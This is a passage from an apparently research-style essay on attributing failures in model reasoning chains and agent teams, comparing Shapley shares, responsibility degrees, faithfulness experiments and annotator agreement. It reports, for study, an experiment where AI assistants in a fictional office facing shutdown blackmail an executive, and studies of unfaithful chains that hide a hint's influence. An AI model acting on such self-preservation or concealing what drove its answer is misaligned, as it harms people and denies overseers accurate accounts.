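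They tested this on a team that solves school mathematics problems, with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combines the solvers' answers and a verifier. They planted many of the faults and expected few failures to have joint causes. Yet in 138 of 145 failures, a solver made an error and the aggregator failed in its duty to keep that error out of the final answer. This is the structure of version A, and a label that names only the solver leaves out the aggregator. In 59% of the Who&When failures, an agent whose role was to verify or coordinate said nothing when the labelled error occurred and was not named in the label. This is weaker evidence, because a role's name does not show that the agent would have caught the error.

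How often an error has joint causes also depends on how duties are assigned. When Du and Chen changed the declared duties but not the causal facts, their findings about who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases.

In the mathematics test, Du and Chen's system had an average error of 0.16 from the correct degrees, compared with 0.22 for Shapley values and 0.59 for a language model that named one culprit. But Du and Chen defined the correct degrees by Chockler and Halpern's rule and the agents' duties, so a Shapley method, which follows a different rule, would show an error even if it calculated its own shares perfectly. A test with 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault depends less on this choice. The language models blamed someone every time, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "NONE".

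### The objection that there is nothing to divide

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that when causes interact, no one can say how much each contributed to a single event. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can count the bricks each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin calls it absurd to compare their contributions by measuring the volumes of mortar and brick (*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, 2006). It is equally absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

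In the theatre sum, this objection applies to dividing the joint 0.49. If that part were zero, all four rules in the table would give the same shares, just as all reasonable methods of counting agree about two men who both lay bricks. The joint part is zero in an exam that takes off two marks for each separate mistake, but usually not in a chain with a single right or wrong answer.

Researchers often avoid the problem by asking instead how much of the variation across a population is due to each cause. Lewontin objects that the answer depends on the population. If we apply this analysis to many runs of version A, the slip accounts for 23% of the variation in outcomes, the check for 23%, and the interaction between them for 54%. With the worse check, the figures are 74%, 8% and 18%, so the slip's share more than triples even though the model multiplies exactly as before.

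Epidemiologists have a similar difficulty with diseases. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe each case of a disease as the result of a complete set of component causes, all of them necessary to that set. They illustrate the consequences with invented rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people a year:

| | Does not drink | Drinks |
|---|---|---|
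| Does not smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, stopping smoking would prevent 9 of 12 cases, or 75%, and stopping drinking would prevent 8 of 12, or 67%. These shares add up to 142% because we count the cases that need both causes twice. Rothman and Greenland say that such totals have no upper limit. They mention scientists who argued that work could not cause as much as 40% of cancers, because smoking, diet and other causes already accounted for most of the 100%. The argument fails because one case can have several causes. In version A, preventing slips would prevent every failure, and so would a perfect check, for a total of 200%.

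Rothman and Greenland also describe a kind of fowl that develops yellow legs only if it has certain genes and eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will think the trait is genetic, while one who feeds different kinds of corn to a single susceptible breed will think it comes from the diet. They conclude that there is "no reasonable way to allocate a portion" to either genes or diet.

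The Shapley value can still divide the cancer cases. It gives smoking the average of 3 and 9, which is 6, and drinking the average of 2 and 8, which is 5. The remaining case of the 12 is the background rate. If neither habit ever prevents a cancer, smoking alone explains 3 of the 12 cases, drinking alone explains 2, and 6 need both. The Shapley value splits those 6 equally, but the rates don't show that smoking is responsible for half of each case.

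### Division as a convention

Defenders of shares can accept that there is no fact about how much of an error is due to each step, and still argue that the blame can be divided fairly. If one man mixes the mortar for a wall and another lays the bricks, an agreement to split the pay equally can be fair even if there is no fact about how much of the wall is due to each of them. Shapley's conditions can provide the basis for a similar agreement about steps. People who accept them, and who agree on what counts as a player and what to compare the run with, will all arrive at the same shares.

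Shapley shares still depend on how the reasoning is divided into steps. In the simple version of A, each mistake gets 1/2. If someone splits the check into two steps, both of which had to go wrong for it to miss the slip, the slip and the two parts of the check each get 1/3. The split alone raises the check's total share from 1/2 to 2/3. Each of the three steps would still have a degree of responsibility of 1, since correcting any one of them would be enough to prevent the error.

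The best test of a convention for dividing blame is whether it serves its purpose. In training, a division is good if the model learns well from it, and experiments by Cao and colleagues suggest that Shapley shares can meet that standard. In a dispute over who should pay for an accident, the parties also need a rule they consider fair. Du and Chen describe their verdicts as material for courts and insurers, not as an apportionment of legal liability.

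Shares are more likely to mislead developers who are deciding what to repair. Perfect multiplication would prevent all the failures in version A, but a report that the multiplication was "50% responsible" for them suggests that it would prevent only half. In version B, correcting an error with the same 50% share would prevent none.

Counting combinations of causes is safer in such cases. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this with "causal pie weights", which assign cases of a disease to classes of complete causes and always add up to 100%. A developer could do the same with failed runs, recording, for example, how many involved both a slip and a missed check and how many involved only a misread price. Every failure in version A would belong to the first group, and the developer would not have to decide how much of each failure to blame on the multiplication.

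## Causes that no single written step contains

In version D of the theatre sum, the model never subtracts the £100 hall fee, so it answers £1,280 instead of £1,180. A reader who checks the chain for a false statement won't find one.

### Where to put an omission

Some definitions of error exclude such failures. In *InT* (2026), a method for repairing a model's reasoning, a critical error must be a factual error or logical fallacy that the model does not later correct. Nothing in version D clearly meets that definition. Versions C and D are both counterexamples to Jia and colleagues' assumption that a wrong answer always comes from a wrong step.

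The model never wrote down a plan that one could blame for the error. If it had begun with "I will count the seats for sale and multiply by the price", a grader could mark that sentence as incomplete and call it the first wrong step. Whether version D has a faulty step would then depend on whether the model happened to write its plan down.

If one step must be named, the closing statement is the best choice, because only that step had to take the hall fee into account. A reminder in any earlier step would probably have corrected the answer, so those steps would also pass the but-for test, but a step that counts seats has no need to mention the fee. Even so, the model may have overlooked the fee from the start.

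The remaining option is to say that the chain lacks a subtraction of £100, without assigning the fault to any particular step. This description seems the most accurate, because the fault is a mismatch between the whole chain and the question.

Other omissions are easier to trace to a single step. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) examines cases where the model DeepSeek-R1 failed to find a route through a network. In 15 of 20 samples that the researchers inspected by hand, the model left out a connection that it needed and had already seen. Its later steps were consistent with the incomplete list of connections and led it to conclude that there was no route. If a step is supposed to list every connection from a point and misses one, that step is wrong.

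The missing part of the reasoning can also be several steps long. In a puzzle from *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026), a fox has 7 "ashen frosts". Under the puzzle's rules, entering a certain garden makes the fox starve, starving makes it drop three other objects, and each dropped object makes it lose two ashen frosts. The correct answer is 7 − 3 × 2 = 1. The model used the true starting fact but ignored the rules and answered 7.

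People find omissions hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one explanation of a model's moral judgement about a picture and a short text. Participants reported an error in 39.4% of the explanations with a planted omission, compared with 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations. The wording may have widened the gap, because participants had to say whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", and some may not have counted an omission as either. However, models given the same task also missed omissions more often than the other errors.

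### The five-minute walk

In a team of agents, one agent's omission can look like another's carelessness. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, which introduces CHIEF, a method for failure attribution. A task included the condition "5-minute walk", and the team's result broke it. The failure became visible at step 19, but its cause could have been an omission at step 14 by the orchestrator, the agent that instructs the others, or negligence at step 16 by the web search agent.

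The paper describes step 14 in two ways. According to the main text, the orchestrator may have omitted the condition, but according to a caption, it marked the condition and the web agent overlooked it. The full text of the instruction should settle this factual part of the dispute. If the orchestrator passed the condition on clearly, step 14 is sound. If it did not, the web agent may have done what it was asked, unless it could also see the original task. A record of what each agent received would help here, as it would with the missing inputs in other agent logs.

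Even a complete record might leave a choice of which step to blame. Suppose the orchestrator mentioned the five-minute limit in its notes but not in its instruction to the web agent, which could see both. Either a better instruction or a more careful reading would have prevented the error, so the two lapses jointly caused it.

CHIEF has a rule for deciding whether a planner or the agent carrying out its plans is responsible when the team repeats a failed action. If the planner keeps giving equivalent instructions, the planner is responsible. In one example, a web agent reported that the version it was looking for was out of date and linked to a newer one, but the planner told it to keep searching for the old version. If the planner corrects its instructions and the other agent keeps ignoring them, that agent is responsible. In another example, a planner asked for 24-hour self-service printing,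 received a result that was not self-service, repeated the condition and got another unsuitable result.

The rule works because repetition shows who had a chance to adapt. It helps less with a single lapse like the five-minute walk. On the long Who&When logs, CHIEF identified the labelled agent in 77.6% of failures but the labelled step in only 29.3%. Some gap is expected, because there are fewer agents than steps to choose from. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they look for one decisive cause and have not yet tested the method on failures that build up from several minor deviations.

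### Whether the written chain produced the answer

Even when a chain contains a plainly false step, that step may not have caused the wrong answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes between a question influencing the answer through the written chain and influencing it directly, without going through the chain. Researchers call a chain faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Correcting a step in an unfaithful chain may not change the answer.

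Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how closely models follow what they have written. They took chains that led to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer:

| Model | School mathematics | Exam questions in many subjects | Harder reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
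| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The first two models followed a corrupted step more often on tasks they found harder. The third, which was trained for reasoning, mostly recovered. On a hard arithmetic task, Gemma went wrong after 64.5% of corrupted numbers, so the kind of error planted does not fully explain the low figure for school mathematics. The automatic scoring exaggerated the effect on the harder tasks. Two people checked a random sample of continuations on these tasks and found that 24% followed the error, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The order of the three kinds of task stayed the same.

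Evidence from the internal activity of much larger models also suggests that question difficulty matters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) from their internal activity as they wrote. On exam questions that mostly needed recall, the classifiers could predict the answer long before another model could predict it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the two kinds of prediction improved at more similar rates. Stopping the models once the classifier was confident saved up to 80% of the text on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy, so much of the later text on the easy questions was unnecessary.

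Long chains can mix steps that matter with steps that don't. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly altered the numbers in one step and measured the change in the model's confidence in its original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step was necessary, and once with the earlier steps altered too, to see whether it could support the answer without them. If the two changes are *N* and *S*, the step's score is

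½(|*N*| + |*S*|).

On a set of competition-style mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps by Kimi-K2.6, a recent open model, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. In another model, removing the lower-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy. The first false statement could be in one of these low-scoring steps and have had almost no effect.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested twelve open reasoning models on 7,186 problems in seven areas, from coding to legal decisions. They started each model's reasoning with a flawed argument for an answer that the model had not given on its own. The model counted as faithful if two conditions held:

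1. Both its original output and its new one were coherent, so that it explained any change of position.
2. The planted argument changed the position of either its reasoning or its final answer.

By this test, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Only 24% of coding outputs and 28% of mathematical ones passed, compared with 70% of legal ones. This doesn't mean that the chain was irrelevant half the time, because a model that openly rejects the planted argument and keeps its original answer fails the second condition even though it has reasoned well. The more common failure was incoherence, which includes silent correction. In the theatre sum, a chain with a silent correction would go from 170 − 20 = 150 to 160 × £8 = £1,280 without comment, so the answer would not depend on the written slip.

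A factor that influences the answer may also never appear in the written reasoning. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), a study of five models, found that the chain of thought did not always mention the internal concepts that helped produce the answer.

Finally, the written steps may produce a wrong answer together without any of them standing out. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ran 50 rollouts after each step to estimate how likely a model was to reach the answer it eventually gave. When a model with 1.7 billion parameters reasoned at length and got the answer wrong, its chance of giving that wrong answer rose gradually in 59% of cases. In 24%, a single step accounted for at least half of the rise. Without the lengthy reasoning, sudden rises were slightly more common than gradual ones. Because the model that reasoned at length was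 small and the researchers left out its longest responses, the proportions may differ in stronger models. But where the rise is gradual, even the step with the largest change explains only a small part of the failure.

The wording of a step may not reveal how much it mattered. In one chain of thought, the model twice suggested that it might have made an error. The first suggestion had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer, but the second raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

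### Mistakes that come back

If someone deletes a sentence from a chain and lets the model continue, the model may write the same thing later in other words. The experiments in *Thought Anchors* required only the immediate replacement to differ in meaning, so they could miss this. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with the problem by deleting the idea repeatedly:

1. Delete the sentence and let the model continue from that point.
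2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is close enough, add one to the score, delete that sentence too and let the model continue from there.
4. Stop when no close match appears, or after a set number of rounds.

The score is the sentence's resilience. To measure how much the sentence matters, the researchers then use only the continuations in which its content never returns:

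importance++(*Sᵢ*) = *D*_KL[*p*(*A′* | *Tⱼ* ≉ *Sᵢ* for all *j* ≥ *i*) ‖ *p*(*A*)].

Here *Sᵢ* is the original sentence, *Tⱼ* is the sentence at position *j* in the new text, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". *A* is the outcome when the model keeps the sentence, and *A′* is the outcome when its content is absent. *D*_KL is the same divergence as in *Thought Anchors*.

Macar and colleagues applied this to a fictional office in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four models, they collected 20 chains that led to blackmail. A reader would probably have picked a sentence about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", as the cause of the blackmail. But these sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no influence on the decision, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that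 formed a plan had more influence. The older measure had rated all the kinds of sentence about equally.

These results suggest that a mistake that keeps returning after deletion comes from the model's disposition rather than from one sentence. Suppose the mistake returns with probability *r* in each round, independently of earlier rounds. With no limit on the number of rounds, its average resilience is *r*/(1 − *r*), which is about 0.4 for *r* = 0.3 and 19 for *r* = 0.95. When *r* = 0.95, correcting one sentence does little good because the model will almost certainly make the mistake again.

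If a mistake returns after we delete it, that is only limited evidence that the model is disposed to make it, because each continuation starts from the same earlier text. If we delete step 2 of version A, 170 − 20 = 150, the model will write 150 again every time. The step's resilience is as high as the test allows, but only because of the slip in step 1. The evidence is better if the mistake returns when the model starts again from the question alone, and better still if it also returns when we reword the question or set a similar problem.

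Macar and colleagues use a general-purpose language tool to compare the meanings of sentences, and it might treat "12 × 15 = 170" and "12 × 15 = 180" as nearly the same. Their method could then count a correction as a return of the mistake. Comparing the numbers would be safer for arithmetic.

A written step can still be a cause of an error even when the model has a firmly established disposition to make that mistake. The model's tendency to multiply wrongly explains why it wrote 170, and the 170 then made the answer wrong. Recurrence is good evidence that correcting the sentence alone won't keep the error from returning, but it isn't evidence that the sentence played no part in this run.

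Experiments with planted errors, such as those by Jia and Mu, may underestimate the influence of a model's own mistakes. In the blackmail scenario in *Thought Branches*, sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from other chains had little effect on the decision, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model generated in context had much larger effects.

### Causes before the first step

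A failure can also begin before the model writes anything, just as a hospital accident can begin with a latent condition such as a badly designed machine. Suppose the theatre question were "How much does a full house make? The hall costs £100." The right answer is £1,280 if "make" means takings and £1,180 if it means profit. Every step of version D would be correct if "make" meant takings, so the fault would lie partly in the question. If the question never mentioned the fee, the model could not have subtracted it.

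An error can also come from a faulty tool. If a web page wrongly gives the ticket price as £9, a step that repeats this price reports its source accurately. Jia and Mu's corrupted steps are meant to represent such cases, in which a model receives a wrong step it did not write. Their results suggest that whether the false price makes the answer wrong depends partly on how hard the model finds the task.

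The prompt can also determine the answer before the reasoning begins. Du and colleagues asked a small model to judge 100 people's conduct, then added a cue suggesting that the person was not in the wrong. The model's agreement with the suggested answer rose from 37% to 95%, while the share of its chains of reasoning with at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer fell from 58% to 15%.

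Earlier studies called a chain unfaithful if a hint changed the answer and the chain did not mention it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reproduced those studies' findings, with at least 80% of chains failing this test. But they argue that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they sampled 16 chains per question from one model, the chance that at least one chain mentioned a professor's suggestion was nearly 90%. Sampling more chains made little difference when the hint was hidden in the formatting, so incompleteness does not explain every case. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through a chain that never mentions it.

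Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's hint made a model more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they copied the opening sentences of a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it, then had the model continue from them with no hint in the prompt. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Models with a hint also wrote "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, 30% less often. Part of the hint's effect was therefore to make the model leave out something it would otherwise have written, which no one could find by checking the sentences that remain.

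The causes can go back to training. Han and colleagues compared versions of two model families before and after reinforcement learning. All the versions had already learned from worked examples. The share of faithful outputs fell from 60.1% to 46.3% in one family and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other. The researchers suggest that the usual rewards for format and correct answers don't encourage a model to keep its reasoning consistent with its answer. Two families are limited evidence about reinforcement learning in general. But if training has made silent corrections common, the cause is not in any single step of a particular chain.

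### Using the step where a cause first appears

A step number can still help a developer when the cause lies outside the written steps. Such a cause often enters the record at a definite point, which may be a good place to act even if nothing there is at fault. The false price of £9 appears when the agent reads the web page, so the developer can make the agent compare it with a second source before using it. In the five-minute-walk case, a check on the web agent's result at step 16 could catch the unmet condition whether the orchestrator or the web agent failed to apply it. In *InT*, the repair can also come at a later step than the error. After finding a critical error, the model looks for steps it could rewrite to guide the solution away from it.

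This is a good reason to name a step when the cause arrives as a recognisable piece of text, such as a tool result or an instruction. It works less well for the professor's hint, whose influence on the chain grew gradually. The step where that influence "first appears" would depend on how small a change the developer could detect. In version D, no step mentions the fee, so the developer would have to compare the final answer with the question to notice that it is missing.

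## Agreement among judges about the faulty step

Researchers usually test failure attribution methods by comparing their answers with labels from human experts. When experts read the same run and blame different steps, one of them may have made a mistake, they may have understood the question differently, or the failure may have several causes. Most benchmarks settle such disagreements before publishing their labels, but MP-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, keeps them.

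### Three experts working alone

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) built MP-Bench from 289 logs of agent teams. Of these, 169 came from Magentic-One and averaged 33 steps, while 120 came from teams assembled by an algorithm and averaged 8 steps. Three people, whose experience in AI ranged from 5 to more than 10 years, each spent about 115 hours on the logs. They worked separately, judged every step and could mark any number of steps as faulty. For each step they marked, they explained what was wrong and what the agent should have done.

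Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. The researchers conclude that failure attribution is "inherently non-deterministic", meaning that one failure can have several valid attributions.

The experts agreed more than these percentages suggest. For every 100 marked steps, they made about 160 marks (3 × 16.2 + 2 × 27.8 + 56.1), and only 56 of those were on steps that no other expert marked. So when an expert marked a step, at least one of the other two agreed 65% of the time. The agreement was probably much better than chance. If each expert had marked a random fifth of all steps, all three would have agreed on only 1.6% of the marked ones. They would have had to mark more than half of all steps to reach 16.2% by chance. The paper doesn't report how many steps they marked in total, or any measure of agreement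 that corrects for chance.

### An undefined question

The experts may have disagreed because nobody had told them exactly what to look for. The paper calls the marked steps "failure-inducing", but the written guide only required the experts to judge whether each action was correct, and an incorrect action can be harmless. According to the guide, a log's final answer may also be correct, in which case a marked step caused no failure.

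Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo annotate version A of the theatre sum with this guide. Ana marks step 1, because the error began there. Ben marks steps 1 and 4, because the model made a new mistake in each. Cleo marks all five steps, because each one states or accepts a wrong figure. Of the five marked steps, one (20%) has three votes, one (20%) has two and three (60%) have one. This is close to the MP-Bench result, even though the three annotators agree about everything that happened in the run.

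The instructions also required the experts to mark every occurrence of a repeated failure, which could have multiplied the disagreements. If only one of them thought a web agent's search strategy was wrong, and the agent used it in six turns, that single difference of opinion would count as six disagreements.

In and colleagues illustrate their view with a run in which one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another considers it acceptable to start by writing code. The analysts disagree about what the agents should have done, and norms of this kind also guide causal selection. If the task allowed both approaches, the log can't show that either analyst is right. But someone could rerun the task with a web search first to find out whether that would have prevented the failure.

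The fact that a failure can have several causes does not explain the disagreement in MP-Bench very well, because the experts could mark more than one step. If all three experts wanted to mark every mistake that contributed to the failure in version A, they should all mark both the slip and the missed check, so they would mark more steps but still agree on which ones.

The other two experts may also have overlooked some of the steps that only one expert marked. The experts spent about 31 minutes on each Magentic-One log, which is less than a minute per step. Showing each expert the others' marks and reasons would help separate oversights from real disagreements. The researchers instead had a language model merge the reasons for each step into one explanation.

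### Scoring models against a ranking

MP-Bench ranks steps by how many of the three experts marked them, from three down to one. The researchers recommend that developers deal with the steps in that order. For the theatre sum, Ana, Ben and Cleo's ranking would be step 1, then step 4, then the other three steps tied.

To test a model, the researchers run it three times, count its votes in the same way and compare the two rankings with a score called nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). If *gᵢ* is the value of the step that the model puts in position *i*, its ranking earns

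DCG = Σ *gᵢ* / log₂(*i* + 1).

Dividing this by the result for the experts' own ranking gives a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a model ranks step 4 first and step 1 second, with the other three steps after them. If each step's value is its number of votes, the model gets 5.21 out of a possible 5.58, a score of 0.93. A stricter version, which uses 2*ᵍ* − 1 in place of *g*, gives 0.86. A benchmark like Who&When would accept only step 1 and give the same model no credit.

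These are some of the results for the top five positions, with the stricter version:

| | Magentic-One logs | Logs from automatically assembled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Best combination of three models | 0.50 | 0.82 |

According to In and colleagues, models can attribute failures well, and the results on Who&When were near random because that benchmark requires a single answer. The models did do better than a random ranking on MP-Bench, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to show why. The Who&When results came from single attempts by GPT-4o, an older model, whereas MP-Bench combines three attempts. The scores also measure different things, as the theatre example shows. A fairer test would apply both kinds of score to the same answers, for instance by also counting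 how often a model's top step was one that all three experts had marked. Scoring each expert against the other two would also help, because without a human score it is hard to say whether 0.44 is good.

The researchers also suggest that a model's repeated answers reflect different perspectives, like those of the experts. If so, removing the randomness from the answers should have lowered the models' scores a lot. Four of the five models tested this way scored within 0.02 of their best without randomness, and only the smallest, Qwen3-8B, did clearly worse. Combining different models helped more. However, combining judges also helps when there is one right answer and each judge makes different mistakes. For example, the average of three people's estimates of a crowd's size is usually better than a typical single estimate.

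The models' explanations are better evidence for the researchers' view. GPT-5.1 compared them with the experts' explanations and gave every model except Qwen3-8B an average score of at least 7.4 out of 10. The scores depend on the judge, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations of the Magentic-One failures averaged 8.8 when GPT-4.1 judged them and 7.5 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged them itself.

### Mathematicians looking for the first error

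The experts who labelled ProcessBench had a clearer question, since they were looking only for the earliest error. Zheng and colleagues report how often the first three experts all gave the same answer:

| Source of the problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
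| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

These figures leave out the roughly 30% of solutions that the researchers discarded, nearly all because too few experts agreed. The first three experts agreed on 66% of the remaining solutions, which is only about 46% of all the solutions they examined.

The first wrong step is unique by definition, so disagreement about where it is doesn't show that the question has no answer. The experts agreed less on harder problems, which suggests they often had trouble with the mathematics. Some of the disagreement may still come from the definition, because a missing justification can count as an error and mathematicians can differ about how much justification a step needs.

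The 46% and the 16.2% in MP-Bench don't show that people agree more about mathematics than about agents, because the two figures measure different things. The 46% is a share of solutions, and each expert gave one answer per solution, while the 16.2% is a share of steps, and an expert could mark any number of them. The mathematical figures do show that experts don't agree reliably even with a shared definition, a reference solution and a text of fewer than ten steps.

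### Programmers looking for the same bugs

Professional programmers agreed rather well in a similar experiment. In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (2017), Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues asked eleven software engineers and one researcher to investigate 27 real bugs in two widely used programs. For each bug, participants received the code, a short report and a test that failed because of the bug. Working separately, they named three to five parts of the code needed to explain the root cause, described how the error came about and wrote a repair.

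For most bugs, more than 75% of the participants named the same location. On average, 10 of the 12 gave essentially the same diagnosis, and the others were less confident in theirs. Böhme and colleagues conclude that explaining an error is not subjective.

Even when participants agreed on a bug's cause, it could involve several lines and be fixed in more than one way. A typical diagnosis mentioned about ten statements, often in different functions or files. For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one participant wrote a correct fix that was conceptually different from the developers' own. In one bug, a command meant to list files less than two days old instead listed files exactly two days old. A function moved a marker forward along the user's input each time it ran, so on its second run it missed the minus sign that meant "less than". Participants could fix this by giving the function a copy of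 the marker, or by moving the marker back afterwards.

Unlike MP-Bench's experts, the programmers knew from the bug report what the program should have done, and they could run the code to test their ideas. The two studies also measure agreement differently. Böhme and colleagues looked at the most popular location for each bug, whereas MP-Bench's percentages count every step that anyone marked. In the theatre sum, Ana, Ben and Cleo all marked the most popular step, although most of the marked steps were marked by only one of them. The MP-Bench experts might look more like the programmers if we knew how many of them marked the most popular step in each log.

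The programmers' answers can also serve as a benchmark that allows more than one correct location. Saarland University's *About DBGBENCH* suggests counting a location as important if at least half the participants named it independently, and crediting an automated method for finding any important location. The same rule would accept the 44% of marked steps in MP-Bench that were marked by two or three experts.

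### Hospital analysts and the same incident

Investigating a hospital incident is more like investigating an agent run than debugging software is, because the investigator seldom has a test to run. Smits, Janssen and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of unintended events in hospitals*, studied a method of root cause analysis in which an analyst draws a tree of causes and then classifies the root causes. They had 150 reports analysed a second time and compared the two sets of root cause descriptions. The descriptions agreed in 54% of cases, agreed partly in 17% and did not agree at all in 29%. Analysts also differed in how many causes they found, with a kappa of 0.46. Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

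The second analysis used the same written reports, so differences in the evidence cannot explain why 29% of the descriptions did not match. Teams that did their own interviews might agree even less.

People agree more when the categories are broad. Snijders, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2009), in *Feasibility and reliability of PRISMA-Medical for specialty-based incident analysis*, gave test cases to safety committees in intensive care units for newborns and a surgical unit for children. The committees agreed well on whether a root cause was technical, organisational or human (kappa 0.70 to 0.81). They agreed less on the broad type of human error (0.53 to 0.59), and least on finer distinctions within one of those types (0.40 to 0.47). Similarly, TraceElephant's annotators agreed more about the responsible agent than about the responsible step.

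A study at a Dutch university hospital suggests that an unclear definition can reduce agreement more than a hard case does. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018), a committee reassessed the records of 50 patients who had died, without seeing its earlier verdicts. It was fairly consistent about whether care had harmed the patient (kappa 0.64) but not about whether the harm was preventable (0.32). When a different doctor reviewed the record and presented it to the committee the second time, the kappa for preventability was only 0.03, although the small number of cases makes that figure very uncertain.

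Klein and colleagues think the reason is that nobody has defined preventability clearly. Their own definition counted harm as preventable if, in retrospect, "certain measures" could have prevented it. This but-for test leaves open which measures count. One doctor might consider only what the staff could reasonably have done that night, and another might include hiring more staff. Annotators face the same ambiguity when they imagine how an agent could have acted differently.

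### What discussion adds

Many benchmarks, including Who&When and TraceElephant, use discussion to settle disagreements between annotators. Discussion can uncover a fact that some of them missed. If one annotator of version B has not noticed that the price should be £8, a colleague can point to the question. But when two annotators of version A disagree about whether to blame the slip or the missed check, there is no further fact to find, so they can only agree on a rule.

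*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* gives an example of such a rule. Its annotators accepted that an agent might search several times with different keywords. But if the agent repeated an equivalent search after getting the same useless result, they marked every attempt after the first as contributing to the failure. The paper also reports that annotators discussed unclear cases, such as those where either an agent's reasoning or an uninformative tool result could explain the failure, until they agreed. Both explanations may be true, so agreeing on one would not make the other false.

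Researchers can test whether discussion finds facts by having separate groups discuss the same cases. Discussion will make people within a group agree more, but separate groups will agree more only if it leads them to the same answer. Klein and colleagues cite a medical study by Hofer and colleagues in which discussion between pairs of reviewers hardly changed the overall reliability, with a kappa of 0.36 before and 0.40 after. Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues (2008) reached a similar conclusion in *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessment of adverse events does not improve*, a study of Dutch hospital records in which two doctors reviewed each record and discussed any disagreements.

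Both studies were about harm to patients and the quality of their care, not the cause of an incident, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. But Who&When and TraceElephant each relied on one group of three annotators, so we don't know whether another group would have settled on the same steps.

### Where the disagreements come from

Vague definitions probably explain much of the disagreement in MP-Bench, and a clearer question would remove some of it. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, for example, define a set of failure-related steps that starts with the decisive error and includes every later step it affects. By this definition, Cleo has listed the whole set for version A and Ana has named its first member, so their answers don't conflict. Researchers could test this explanation by asking new annotators which single corrections would have made each run in the MP-Bench logs succeed.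 If vague definitions were the problem, the new annotators should agree much more than the original ones did.

Missing information causes other disagreements. The logs given to MP-Bench's experts listed each agent's actions but had no separate field for its inputs. In the five-minute walk example, two experts could therefore disagree about whether the web agent ever saw the condition, and discussion could not settle the question. Chen and colleagues found that models have the same difficulty when the agents' inputs in TraceElephant are hidden. Nobody has measured how much a fuller record would improve agreement among people.

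When an error has several real causes, annotators disagree mainly if they have to choose one. If the form has room for only one step, three well-informed annotators of version A could split indefinitely between the slip and the missed check. They should agree once they can list both. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach to automated methods. For failures with several causes, it scores a ranking of candidate steps and does not assume that one of them is uniquely responsible.

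A split vote is therefore good evidence of several causes only if the annotators had the full record, understood the question the same way, and named steps whose correction would each have prevented the failure. A unanimous vote doesn't prove a single cause. Three annotators who follow the earliest-error rule will all name step 1 in every failure of version A, although none of those failures would have happened without the missed check.

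## The use of a single named step for repair and training

Annotators may accept that a failure had several causes and still name one step, because the people who want the label usually want to repair something. The practical case for doing so runs as follows:

1. Anyone who repairs a failed run, or trains a model on it, has to make a change somewhere.
2. A single named step tells them where to start.
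3. If the run succeeds after the change, the choice of step was justified.
4. Naming a single step is therefore worthwhile even when the failure had other causes.

This argument doesn't require the named step to be the only cause of the error, or even the main one. But it assumes that knowing where the error is helps, and that a successful repair is evidence for the choice of step.

### Replacing the first error

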